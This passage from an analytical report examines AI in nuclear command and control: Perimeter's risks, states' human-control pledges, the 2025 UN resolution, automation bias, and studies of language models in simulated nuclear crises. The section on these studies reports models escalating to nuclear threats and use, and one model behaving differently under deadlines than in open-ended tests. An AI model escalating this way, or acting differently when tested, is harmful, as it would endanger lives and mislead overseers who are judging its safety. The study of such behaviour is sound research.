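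In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, an August 2026 article for a wider audience, Schwartz and Horowitz wrote that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. This oversimplifies the results, because the politicians surveyed did not find automated threats significantly more credible. But the article usefully distinguishes Perimeter, which was defensive because it threatened only an enemy who had already attacked with nuclear weapons, from a system that could use the same technology to protect a land grab.

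If the effect is real, it would benefit the state making the threat but would not necessarily make nuclear war less likely. Suppose NATO would defy a threat under human control half the time, and Putin would then carry it out one time in ten. The risk of nuclear use is 0.5 × 0.1, or 5 per cent. Now suppose automation makes NATO nine percentage points less likely to defy him, but the machine responds to defiance by launching nine times in ten. The risk is 0.41 × 0.9, or about 37 per cent. To bring it back to 5 per cent, automation would have to reduce the chance of defiance to less than 6 per cent. In the first public survey, 42 to 47 per cent of respondents still supported crossing the line. A parliamentary survey cannot predict what a government would do, but none of these results comes close to the almost complete submission that would make an automated threat safe.

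The experiments also removed the need to judge whether the system existed and was on, which might be the hardest part of the threat in practice. A government facing a real ultimatum would have to make that judgment, and if it wrongly guessed that the other side was bluffing, the machine would launch anyway.

### How a backup could fire by mistake

Barrett's paper includes a fault tree for Perimeter, a diagram that works backwards from an accident to the events that could cause it. In this tree, a mistaken launch can happen only if an operational system exists and Russian leaders switch it on during a conventional war or what they believe is a crisis. The system must also receive false signs of an American nuclear attack, and the operator must let the launch proceed.

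The false signs are an apparent nuclear explosion near Moscow and a loss of communications at about the same time. The explosion could be a nuclear terrorist attack or a large meteoroid. Communications could fail because of hackers, criminals or a technical fault. Barrett also mentions a possible attack by a third country, such as China.

He does not put numbers on the tree, but for meteoroids a rough estimate is possible. He cites data showing that about one a year explodes somewhere in the world with the energy of at least 20 kilotons, roughly that of the Nagasaki bomb. An area within 100 kilometres of Moscow is about one sixteen-thousandth of the Earth's surface, so such an explosion should happen there about once in 16,000 years. If Perimeter is on for 1 per cent of the time, the two should coincide about once in 1.6 million years, and communications would still have to fail. Smaller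 explosions of one kiloton are about eight times as frequent, which does not change the conclusion. (The effects can be confusing, though. American satellites registered a meteoroid over the Pacific in October 1990 as a possible nuclear explosion, and the Defense Department needed months to establish what it was.)

Such a coincidence is unlikely because the events are unrelated. A nuclear attack by terrorists or a third country is more worrying because it could trigger the sensors and cut the links at the same time. A group that wanted a war might also attack during a crisis.

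Barrett imagines such a case. Two days into a Russian nuclear alert, terrorists explode a bomb near Washington, and two minutes later another goes off in the Moscow region. The official in the bunker feels the second explosion and sees that the sensors have classified it as nuclear and that headquarters has gone silent. He does not know that Washington has also been hit. His screen shows that every condition is met, and he has an hour to decide without further information.

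Barrett notes that isolating Perimeter from the internet would not fully protect it from cyberattack. In 2008, for example, a foreign intelligence agency got into classified American military networks when somebody plugged an infected flash drive into a laptop. An intruder might try to activate Perimeter, fake its readings or stop it working. Even an attempt to disable it could be dangerous, because cutting its communications would satisfy one of the conditions for launch. Barrett warns that merely knowing the United States has weapons for disrupting communications may make operators more likely to interpret an ordinary failure as the start of an attack.

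There is some evidence that people would attack flaws in an opponent's nuclear command system if they could. Schwartz and Horowitz describe war games in which officers, officials and academics from several countries had this option, and many of them used it. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of the groups with this advantage went on to launch a nuclear attack.

Nobody can recall missiles launched by mistake. If the launch comes from a system built to act after its leaders are dead, there may also be nobody left to tell the enemy it was a mistake, stop a second wave or negotiate an end to the war. Designers could reduce the danger by adding an override, but an enemy who knows that leaders can stop the machine has less reason to believe the threat of retaliation.

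### When the gain would exceed the added risk

For the restraint argument, the comparison is fairly simple. Consider a crisis in which leaders switch the backup on. Let *m* be the chance that they would have launched on a false alarm without it, *s* the share of those launches that it prevents, and *f* the chance that the backup itself launches by mistake. It makes war by mistake less likely if

*m* × *s* > *f*

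If leaders would make this error in 1 crisis in 1,000 and the backup prevents half of the errors, *f* has to be below 1 in 2,000. If they would almost never launch on warning, and so make the error in only 1 crisis in 100,000, *f* has to be below 1 in 200,000. Nobody can estimate any of these numbers well, but under this formula a backup reduces the risk most when leaders are most prone to the error. A country can also lower *m* directly by deciding not to launch on warning.

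Deterrence adds a term to the left-hand side for real attacks that the backup prevents. Any crises that leaders start or prolong because they feel protected add to the right-hand side. An automated threat like the one in the Estonia scenario would add far more to the right than to the left unless its targets almost always gave in.

Perimeter, as it was probably built, could have reduced the risk of nuclear war more than it added to it, because it waited for explosions, stayed off outside a crisis and had officers who may have been able to refuse to launch. This would also require that Soviet leaders were tempted to launch early and trusted the system enough to resist. Barrett argues that for a Russian system to be reliable today, it would have to distinguish an American attack from a Chinese one, a terrorist bomb or a meteoroid, and be practically immune to tampering. He also warns that leaving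 it on in quiet periods would create a constant risk of a mistaken launch. The automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose is harder to justify, because it responds to warning of an attack and would therefore add to the errors that a backup is supposed to prevent.

Automatic retaliation should also be compared with other ways of making retaliation likely. If a country's submarines and surviving command posts already give *q* = 0.8, the threshold in the model is 83 per cent when *C* = *R*. Adding an automatic backup that raises *q* to 0.95 raises the threshold to 95 per cent. More submarines or better radios might achieve the same modest gain without any chance of firing on false readings. Command missiles that relay only a human order also raise *q*, so a country can have Perimeter's rockets without automating the decision to use them.

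The case is stronger for a country with few missiles and no secure second strike. If *q* is only 0.2, the threshold is 56 per cent, and a backup that raised *q* to 0.9 would raise the threshold to 91 per cent. Schwartz and Horowitz accept that some leaders of such countries might see an automated system as protection against decapitation. But these countries may also have fewer sensors and less money for testing, so their *f* could be high.

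A state might also build the system in a hurry. Reader Supported News' *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes* reports that in war games run by the researcher Jacquelyn Schneider, many players who feared losing command of their forces wanted to fully automate the launch. They rarely specified how the system would work, or whether anyone could install it before the crisis ended.

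## What nuclear-armed states have promised, 2021 to 2026

Since 2022, the United States, Britain, France, China, Russia and India have all publicly promised to keep people in control of nuclear launch decisions. Pakistan supports the principle, while Israel and North Korea have made no comparable statement. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, a factsheet last reviewed in July 2026, calls this a "broad but loose consensus".

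The consensus is loose because the governments worded their promises differently. Some promised human control of every critical step before and after a decision to use nuclear weapons, while others promised it only for the decision itself. A government that made the narrower promise could give most of the remaining work to AI without breaking that promise.

### An American idea

The idea of a formal promise came from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an advisory body set up by Congress and led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In its 2021 report, the commission recommended that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons". The commission also wanted the United States to discuss AI's effect on crisis stability separately with Russia and China.

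Chris McGuire worked for the commission and then at the White House. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former officials, he stressed that the commission wanted to limit AI in the decision to use nuclear weapons, not keep it out of nuclear command and control altogether. He expects AI to help greatly with early warning. When he suggested in mid-2021 that the government adopt such a promise, Pentagon officials found the idea weird and wondered why anyone would let AI make the launch decision. He thinks the promise got into the next policy review almost because they had bigger things to worry about. If so, there was probably little argument about what it would forbid.

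Britain published the first of these promises in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy of June 2022. The government committed to ensuring that "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times", regardless of any use of AI in its strategic systems.

In August 2022 Britain, France and the United States submitted a joint paper to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises those three countries, Russia and China as nuclear powers. They promised human control and involvement in "all actions critical to informing and executing sovereign decisions" on the use of nuclear weapons. The American Nuclear Posture Review, published that October, promised to keep a human in the loop for the same critical actions, but referred specifically to the president's decisions "to initiate and terminate" nuclear use. Pranay Vaddi, who was the senior arms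 control official on the National Security Council staff, told ChinaTalk that the American statement came first and the British and French ones followed, although the joint paper was published before the Posture Review.

### Biden, Xi and the narrower promise

According to The News International, a Pakistani newspaper, Paul Dean of the State Department said in May 2024 that the United States would welcome a similar statement from China and Russia, the other two recognised nuclear powers. That September, a summit in Seoul on the military use of AI adopted a document that repeated the wording of the three-power paper almost exactly. Sixty countries signed it, but the United States, Britain and France were the only recognised nuclear powers among them, according to a policy briefing by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that works on risks from AI. Pakistan also endorsed the document.

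In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed a shorter statement, the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". It doesn't cover the actions that inform the decision or those that carry it out. Vaddi said the United States took a couple of years to obtain this. He said he wouldn't call it an agreement, but that getting the same sentence into both governments' accounts of a meeting was a win by the standards of arms control with China.

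Congress adopted its own wording in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which makes it American policy that AI should not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. The policy does not cover the steps that lead to that decision.

### Statements from 2025 and 2026

China returned to the subject in a white paper on arms control in November 2025. The paper said it was essential for people to "take the ultimate responsibility" and for human control to extend to "all relevant weapons systems", to prevent their unauthorised use. The sentence does not mention nuclear weapons, and "relevant" could mean almost anything. Preventing unauthorised use is also a narrow aim, since it would not rule out a machine that launched missiles exactly as the leadership had programmed it to.

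In 2025, India told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that humans would make any decision to use nuclear weapons. In February 2026 its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Taken literally, this is slightly broader and could include decisions to raise the alert level or move warheads, although he may not have intended the difference.

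Pakistan's statement is less direct. In a submission to the UN, Pakistan noted that some states had committed themselves to "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions". It supported this principle and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. It did not explicitly say that its own weapons would remain under such control, though it presumably meant that.

Three of the recognised nuclear powers addressed human control again in their national reports to the 2026 review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. France referred to the joint promise of 2022. Russia said that human involvement and judgement "play a decisive role" in the field of nuclear weapons, with strict oversight by its highest military and political leaders.

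The Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop, in all cases, "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or end nuclear use. The Arms Control Association treats this as a reaffirmation of the 2022 policy, and it probably was. But the new wording omits the 2022 phrase "all actions critical to", which required a person at each critical action. It could now mean that one person somewhere in the process is enough, although removing the word "critical" could also extend the promise to more of the process.

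The factsheet has no entry for North Korea or for Israel, which has never officially acknowledged having nuclear weapons. However, a North Korean law of September 2022 gives Kim Jong Un sole power over nuclear weapons and also provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system. No other government has come as close to publicly announcing a dead hand. The law does not specify whether "automatically" refers to a machine or to officers with standing orders. Standing orders are more likely, since they need no special technology and the United States had similar ones in the 1960s.

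### What the words would allow

No government has published a list of what its promise forbids. The table gives the most natural reading of each.

| Wording | AI in warning | AI in planning | AI in sending and carrying out orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Human political control" (Britain, 2022) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if politicians remain in control |
| "All actions critical to informing and executing" (three-power paper and US review, 2022) | Allowed, with people controlling the critical steps | Allowed, with people controlling the critical steps | Allowed, with people controlling the critical steps |
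| The decision to use (Biden and Xi, 2024; Pakistan) | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed once a person has decided |
| "Positive human actions in execution" (US Congress, fiscal 2025) | Not covered | Not covered | A person has to act |
| "Decisions regarding nuclear weapons" (India, 2026) | Allowed | Allowed, though people may have to approve the plans | Allowed once a person has decided |
| "Decisive role" (Russia, 2026) | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

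Even the broadest promise permits many uses of AI. Software could detect a missile launch in satellite data, as long as an officer judged the result before anyone treated it as an attack. The United States evidently reads its own promise this way. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes the commander of American nuclear forces as saying in March 2026 that AI was "now integral" to his command's mission because it helped analyse and interpret large streams of data.

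Much depends on what counts as "critical". A government could decide that sorting sensor data is routine and leave it entirely to a machine, though a mistake there could mislead everyone who relies on the data later. The word "executing" suggests that a person must help carry out the order. That would exclude missiles that launch on a radio signal without their crews, as they would have under Perimeter, unless the government argued that the officer who sent the signal was enough. The Biden and Xi sentence would not exclude such missiles, because a person has already made the decision to use them.

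The promises are also vague about when a person has to decide. If Soviet leaders had switched on a fully automatic version of Perimeter during a crisis, they could have claimed that people kept control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, because they had made that decision in advance. The Biden and Xi sentence therefore does not clearly rule out a dead hand, or the automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin want, in which a machine orders a response that the president chose beforehand.

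The 2022 American wording does more to rule out that proposal, since the machine would assess the attack and authorise the launch with no human in the loop. Section 1638 might not stop it, because crews could still turn their keys on the machine's order. The execution would then include positive human actions, even though the president had made no decision about the attack in progress.

The words "initiate and terminate" also do not cover what happens between the first launch and the end of the war. McGuire insisted that a human must make the initial decision, but thought that once nuclear weapons were flying "all bets are off" and AI might make some decisions about further use. Vaddi imagined a president approving a strike option, after which autonomous weapons already in the region would hit their targets without separate approval for each. He added that no American nuclear delivery system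 has this kind of autonomy now. McGuire would be comfortable with a firm rule against fully autonomous nuclear weapons for the foreseeable future because he expects them to add little military value.

Britain's promise of political control raises a different problem. If a letter of last resort told a submarine captain to use his own judgement, a human would make the decision, but not a politician. The government could answer that the prime minister had exercised political control by writing the letter. It could make the same argument if the prime minister had switched on a machine to make the decision.

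### How binding the promises are

None of the international statements is a treaty, and no court or inspector could enforce them. They are declarations of policy, and the governments could withdraw them with another declaration. A new American president can replace the Nuclear Posture Review, but the 2026 report to the treaty conference showed that the promise remained in place after a change of president and party.

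Section 1638 has a firmer status because it is part of an act of Congress. But it is a statement of policy that AI "should not" compromise a principle, and it includes no ban or penalty. In April 2023, members of both parties proposed a stronger measure, the Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act. It would have barred federal spending on any autonomous weapon that could launch a nuclear weapon without meaningful human control. A president could not have set that restriction aside with a new policy review, but the bill did not pass.

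### The vote at the United Nations

In the autumn of 2025 Mexico proposed the first General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command and control. In the resolution, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (UN General Assembly, 2025), member states demanded "human control and oversight" over these systems until the world has eliminated nuclear weapons. They urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies affirming that systems containing AI "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons", and to report voluntarily on how they were carrying this out. Despite the word "demands", the resolution is a recommendation, like other General Assembly resolutions of this kind.

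The resolution is broader than most of the national promises because it applies to the whole command system, not only to critical actions or the decision. It does not ban AI from nuclear systems.

The General Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents, listed in the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025), included six of the nine nuclear-armed states, and the other three abstained. A commentary from RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, called this unsurprising.

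| State | Vote | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| United States, Britain, France | Against | The text did not reflect the benefits of AI well enough |
| Russia | Against | Premature, with no agreed definitions; nuclear-armed states should lead the discussion |
| Israel, North Korea | Against | None in the debate before the vote |
| India | Abstained | Complex subject, no common understanding of key concepts, and possible benefits |
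| China, Pakistan | Abstained | None in the debate before the vote |

The debate took place in the First Committee, which handles disarmament and voted a month before the full assembly. The United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, covers the day before the committee's vote. China, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all spoke that day, but about other resolutions.

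France's *Explanation of vote* (2025), also delivered for Britain and the United States, said in one sentence that the text they had voted against left out the benefits of AI. In the next sentence, the three governments repeated their promise of human control over all critical actions. The text was therefore close to their own policy.

States friendlier to the resolution shared their complaint, so it was not just a pretext. Australia voted in favour but wanted more balance, and Japan abstained because it thought the text should weigh opportunities as well as risks. But a short passage on benefits seems a minor reason to vote against a resolution. Their own promise lets the three governments decide which actions are critical, whereas the resolution covered entire systems and asked them to explain their safeguards to others. That difference may have mattered more to them, although none of them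 said so.

The United States also objected more broadly to UN involvement. It voted against a separate resolution on military AI in general, though it had supported a similar one in 2024. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) quotes its fear of "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". Britain and France neither opposed the general resolution nor abstained on it, so they probably objected only to the nuclear text.

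Some supporters also criticized the nuclear resolution. Egypt regretted that Mexico had given up much of its original ambition and that the nuclear powers had "still elected to turn their back", according to the United Nations' *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). Switzerland thought the text did not address what is distinctive about human control of nuclear weapons, and that one paragraph confused general computer faults with problems specific to AI.

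### Russia's objection to undefined terms

Russia made the most substantial argument against the resolution. Its delegate said that states had no shared definition of artificial intelligence or of human control, so any commitment would be speculative and open to different interpretations. In earlier comments to the UN on military AI, Russia had called human control of weapons that use AI an important constraint, but opposed putting "meaningful human control" and similar phrases into international agreements because they have no clear definition in international law. It wanted to allow several means of exercising control.

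The facts behind this objection are correct. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) found in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* that states have not clearly defined which actions must remain under human oversight. One government may take "human control" to mean a human in the loop, and another may take it to mean a human on the loop. The term "nuclear command, control and communications" also varies in meaning. In China it refers mainly to software and applications, while the American definition includes the whole infrastructure, from warning to directing the forces.

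But the lack of definitions is a reason to negotiate them, and Russia instead used it to argue that the General Assembly should not take up the subject yet. A few months later Russia promised that human judgement would play a "decisive role", which is no clearer than the phrases it had rejected. Russia may not want an outside standard for a command system that includes Perimeter, though there is no direct evidence of this. Its promise is general enough to fit every version of Perimeter that witnesses have described, since all of them required a person to switch the system on.

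India raised a similar concern about undefined concepts, but it abstained and plainly stated its own position on human decisions. Ballawar (2026) argues in *Human Control and India’s Nuclear Doctrine in Age of AI* that India's later statement in Geneva and the resolution are both based on the conviction that human judgement must remain at the core of nuclear decisions.

### Why nobody can check

Even if all nine states agreed on definitions, they would still have trouble confirming that the others were keeping their word. A satellite can photograph a missile silo, and an inspector can count the warheads on a missile, but human approval is a step in a procedure and leaves little physical trace. A system that waits for an officer's approval could use the same computers, cables and missiles as one that does not, and the two might differ by only a few lines of code or a page in a manual.

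A demonstration would also prove little, because a government could remove the approval step hours after showing it to inspectors. To be more certain, inspectors would need continuing access to the software, the codes and the crews' orders. No nuclear-armed state is likely to allow this, because the information would help an enemy block a launch order or forge one.

Perimeter shows how little outsiders can learn even about a fairly simple system. American intelligence saw nothing unusual in its November 1984 test, and despite decades of interviews and documents, outsiders still don't know whether the officers in the bunker were free to refuse.

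AI makes the problem worse, because developers can retrain a model or change its role without building anything visible. SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, surveyed the use of AI in the nuclear systems of China, India and the United States (SIPRI, 2026). Official statements were so unclear that its researchers had to rely on technical journals, media coverage and industry reports to compare the three. Vaddi called the integration of AI into each country's military a well-kept secret. China told the First Committee that nuclear transparency measures in general should be voluntary and suit each country's conditions, which leaves little room for inspections.

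An unverifiable promise may still have some effect at home. An American officer who opposes an automatic system can point to the written policy, and a legislator can ask why a budget request seems to contradict it. Such objections work better in a country with public budgets and open hearings, so the same promise may restrain the United States more than China or Russia.

### The state of the talks

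The five recognised nuclear powers have held an official dialogue on nuclear risks since 2009, but as of February 2025 it did not cover AI, according to the Future of Life Institute. In July 2026 the Arms Control Association found no active discussions among the major nuclear-armed states on how to apply or enforce the principle of human control. That includes the United States and China, which affirmed the principle in November 2024 but have no agreed definition of it and no known way to check compliance.

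UN talks on military AI in general have continued. At informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, India's ambassador said that responsibility for the use of force "cannot be transferred to machines", the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported. Mexico's resolution put nuclear command and AI on the General Assembly's provisional agenda for the session that opened in September 2026. But the states that would have to change their systems have mostly refused to let the General Assembly set the terms.

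The nuclear-armed states don't agree on where else to start. Russia wants to discuss AI as part of strategic stability as a whole, mainly among states that have nuclear weapons. China wants the countries with the largest arsenals to make deep cuts first. The United States complained in November 2025 that neither Russia nor China had engaged in meaningful arms control. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in early 2026, so negotiators can no longer add rules on AI to an existing treaty on those arsenals.

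## Whether a human decision is enough when AI supplies the information

The official promises mostly concern who decides, and they leave governments free to use AI to produce much of the information the decision-maker sees. Herbert Lin, who studies technology and security at Stanford, raised this problem in a talk to Pugwash, a scientists' group that works on nuclear risks. Lin (2025), in *AI and Nuclear Weapons*, asked what would happen if the president was "being informed only by screens driven by GPT". He assumed that keeping a human "in the loop" covers the launch decision, but he was less sure that it covers assessing a warning or recommending targets.

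### What officials confirm and what analysts expect

US Strategic Command speaks openly about what it wants AI to do but says little about particular systems. When Vox asked where AI was used in the command system, Strategic Command referred the question to the Department of Defense, which did not reply. General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in March 2025 that it would use AI "to enable and accelerate decision-making", under human authority. In October 2024, he had argued that AI would help to integrate conventional and nuclear forces, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in 'Tech-Saturated' World* (2025). His successor, Admiral Richard Correll, has continued to push for AI.

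More detail is public about early warning. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes two projects. In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce the number of false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Pentagon, announced plans for software that would combine data from satellites, radars and other intelligence sources, a technique called sensor fusion, and find connections that analysts might miss. Neither announcement shows that the software is running in the nuclear warning system.

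The defence analysts Paul Scharre and Michael Depp wrote in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026) that nuclear AI at the Pentagon was "clearly taking a back seat" to intelligence analysis, planning and office work. They reported some progress, such as the use of AI to protect nuclear command networks from cyberattack. They also noted that the Pentagon had used AI for intelligence analysis and planning in the war with Iran.

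That conventional use may matter more than any use inside the nuclear system. In September 2025, Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, found no evidence that any state intended to put AI directly into nuclear command. But he thought AI's use in neighbouring systems "all but certain", and warned that nuclear decision-makers might not know it was influencing their understanding of events. For example, an analyst might use a language model to summarise intercepted messages. The analyst's report goes into a threat assessment, which an officer reads out on a conference call with the president. The people on the call would not have used AI themselves and might not know that the analyst had.

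A year later, Isabelle Williams wrote in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* that AI was already entering parts of the "nuclear enterprise". She includes intelligence, cyber operations and targeting in that term, as well as formal command, which explains much of the difference between her account and Shanahan's. No official source has confirmed that AI assesses attacks or recommends nuclear strikes for any government.

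### Trusting the machine too much

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested it in a security setting by asking 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Some participants received advice from a human analyst or an AI system. Horowitz and Kahn compared how much participants relied on the advice with how much they knew about AI.

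People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and participants' confidence in their own ability also affected how much they relied on AI.

The participants were members of the public doing an exercise with nothing at stake, so we can't use the results to predict what a trained warning crew would do. But a president and most of his advisers may well know only a little about AI, and the experiment found the most bias among people with that level of knowledge. This finding also suggests that training could help.

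Too little trust in AI is also a problem. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) point out that operators might ignore a system when it is right, or hesitate when speed matters. Even a perfectly designed system could therefore lead to bad decisions.

Agahi's example of acting on a machine's assessment without checking the intelligence comes from the war with Iran. On 28 February 2026 a strike on an elementary school in Minab killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. The American military used AI in that campaign to analyse intelligence and find potential targets, which made targeting much faster. The people responsible failed to catch a terrible mistake, although the use of AI in the campaign does not by itself establish that AI selected the school.

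### Menus, speed and missing data

A president already chooses from a book of options that planners have written. If software picked three options for a particular crisis and ranked them, he could choose freely among them and never learn what it had left out. The order of the options and any numbers shown beside them would also influence him.

People who must decide quickly have no opportunity to question the information AI supplies. Williams doubts that human control means much if AI has left so little time for a decision that people must rely on AI to keep up. Competition makes this reliance more likely. Correll said that the first country to harness AI fully and responsibly for tasks such as sensing, planning and command would gain a "profound, possibly existential advantage", according to GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander*. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*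 argues that beliefs about technological progress, as well as the progress itself, affect how much risk a country will take with AI in nuclear systems. A commander who shares Correll's belief therefore has a reason to accept a system before its testers are satisfied.

Errors may also be hard to trace. Engineers eventually traced the false alarms of June 1980 to a faulty chip, but a wrong judgement by a large AI model usually has no single faulty part. If the model's output feeds other models, the original mistake may be several steps away from where someone notices it. Shanahan warns that small errors could spread through connected systems in this way. An enemy could also introduce errors, for instance with a faked video of a leader's statement.

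The shortage of real data is harder to fix. As Horowitz pointed out, developers have no real missile attack to train a model on. They also have very little data from severe crises between nuclear powers. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key obstacle to safe use. In a crisis, aircraft disperse, submarines leave port and governments jam each other's sensors, so a model trained on quiet years would receive unfamiliar inputs when its answer mattered most. General-purpose models have improved a great deal since Saltini and Pan worried about them inventing facts, but even a more capable model can't be tested against events that have never happened.

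In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in October 2026, the psychologist Paul Slovic and Lin argue that current AI systems could cause a war in three ways: by amplifying blind spots in human thinking, by speeding up escalation and by flooding leaders with information. All three could happen without AI taking control of anything. The first and third could happen even if the AI were accurate, since a leader can misuse accurate information or be overwhelmed by it.

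Slovic has for years studied a blind spot called "psychic numbing", the tendency to feel less for each victim as the number of victims grows. A screen that showed millions of expected deaths as one figure among many would not correct this. But the same software could also reduce information overload, which is one of the main reasons for building it. Slovic and Lin give a good account of how things could go wrong. How often they would go wrong depends on the design of the system and the training of its users, and there is almost no public evidence about either.

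### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In the best-known experiment of 2026, Payne had three language models play rival leaders of fictional nuclear powers in 21 games (*AI Arms and Influence*, 2026). On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. Their options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war and were described in words, without numbers.

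The table shows how often each model reached four levels of escalation.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Level of tactical nuclear use or above | Level of strategic threats or above | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of the games, a figure that news stories and commentators have often repeated. It probably overstates how often the models fired weapons. The measure counts every action at or above a certain rung of the escalation ladder, and the higher rungs include threats, so it would count a model that threatened a strategic strike but never used a nuclear weapon.

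The rules also favoured escalation. The side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a large enough lead won the game. No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. This puzzled Payne, but it is less surprising in a game where the more restrained side usually loses ground. The models saw the result of every turn, though not the ladder's numbers.

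Another rule replaced some nuclear-level actions with more extreme ones, to represent accidents. *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that these accidents could only escalate. Strategic nuclear war occurred three times, and in two of those cases GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action, which the accident rule then escalated. Payne says this plainly, and testing how models cope with accidental escalation is reasonable, but those two cases should not be cited as decisions to destroy the world.

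GPT-5.2 escalated far more often when a game had a deadline. Nine games were open-ended and twelve had a time limit. In the open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was so restrained that it always lost to the other models, and it reached the level of tactical nuclear use only 17 per cent of the time. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won 75 per cent of its games. Only some scenarios had deadlines, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of time from the effect of the story. Real nuclear decisions usually have a deadline, and a tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have judged the model safe.

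*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI. It used single questions instead of games. The researchers wrote 151 scenarios and varied the country and the wording to produce 9,514 prompts. They put each prompt to eight models five times, shuffling the answer options. In the escalation scenarios, every model chose to use nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its responses, but the models threatened to use them in 8 to 22 per cent.

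Part of the gap between the two studies arises because a low chance of nuclear use in a single answer can become a high one over a long crisis. Payne's games lasted about 16 turns on average, so each contained about 31 decisions between the two sides. If every decision carried an independent 2 per cent chance of nuclear use, the chance of at least one use in a game would be 1 − 0.98³¹, or about 47 per cent. The rest of the gap presumably comes from differences in the rules, opponents and models.

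Jensen and colleagues also found that the answers were unstable. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and in 24 per cent the same model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The models chose nuclear options 31 per cent of the time when advising North Korea and about 10 per cent when advising the United States. That difference is not necessarily a bias, since real countries have different doctrines. The researchers used a setting that allows some randomness. A less random setting would probably make the answers more consistent, but it would not make them better. Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also chose nuclear use most often.

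Neither study can show what would happen if a government delegated a launch decision to AI. The models had only a short text to work from, and a military system would have different instructions, data and tools. Developers have also replaced the models with newer ones. Neither study included human participants, so neither measured whether an aggressive recommendation would sway a president. Both cite an earlier comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which models responded more aggressively than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, but that exercise had no nuclear options.

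The studies give a reason not to trust a model just because it behaved well in a test. Its behaviour can change with a deadline or a country's name, or even when nothing else has changed.

### The case for using AI anyway

People are not reliable either. *The Risk of Relying on Cooler Heads to Prevail in Nuclear War* describes how cognitive biases and emotion can distort a leader's judgement in a crisis. The fair comparison is between people with AI and people without it, and there are good reasons to think AI could help with early warning of an attack.

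Agahi gives several examples of checks that software could make. It could compare the heat of a suspected launch with the signatures of known missiles, or monitor the sensors for odd readings that suggest a fault. In June 1980, for example, even a fairly simple program that checked the displays against the sensor data might have flagged the random numbers within seconds, while officers were still telephoning each other.

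The earlier illustrative figures, with a serious false alarm every two years and about a 0.2 per cent chance that an alarm is real, show how much such filtering could achieve. Suppose that software removes nine false alarms in ten and wrongly discards one real attack in a hundred. The chance that an alarm is real becomes

0.00098 / (0.00098 + 0.05) ≈ 0.02

or about 2 per cent. Serious false alarms would come once in 20 years instead of once in two, a large gain, since each one carries some risk.

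But 98 alarms in 100 would still be false, and the officers on duty might never have seen one before. Petrov distrusted his system partly because he knew it had given false alarms. A crew whose system had been right for twenty years would have much less reason to hesitate, so automation bias would be strongest when they most needed to doubt an alarm. Exercises with realistic false alarms could reduce this problem, though crews usually know when they are in an exercise.

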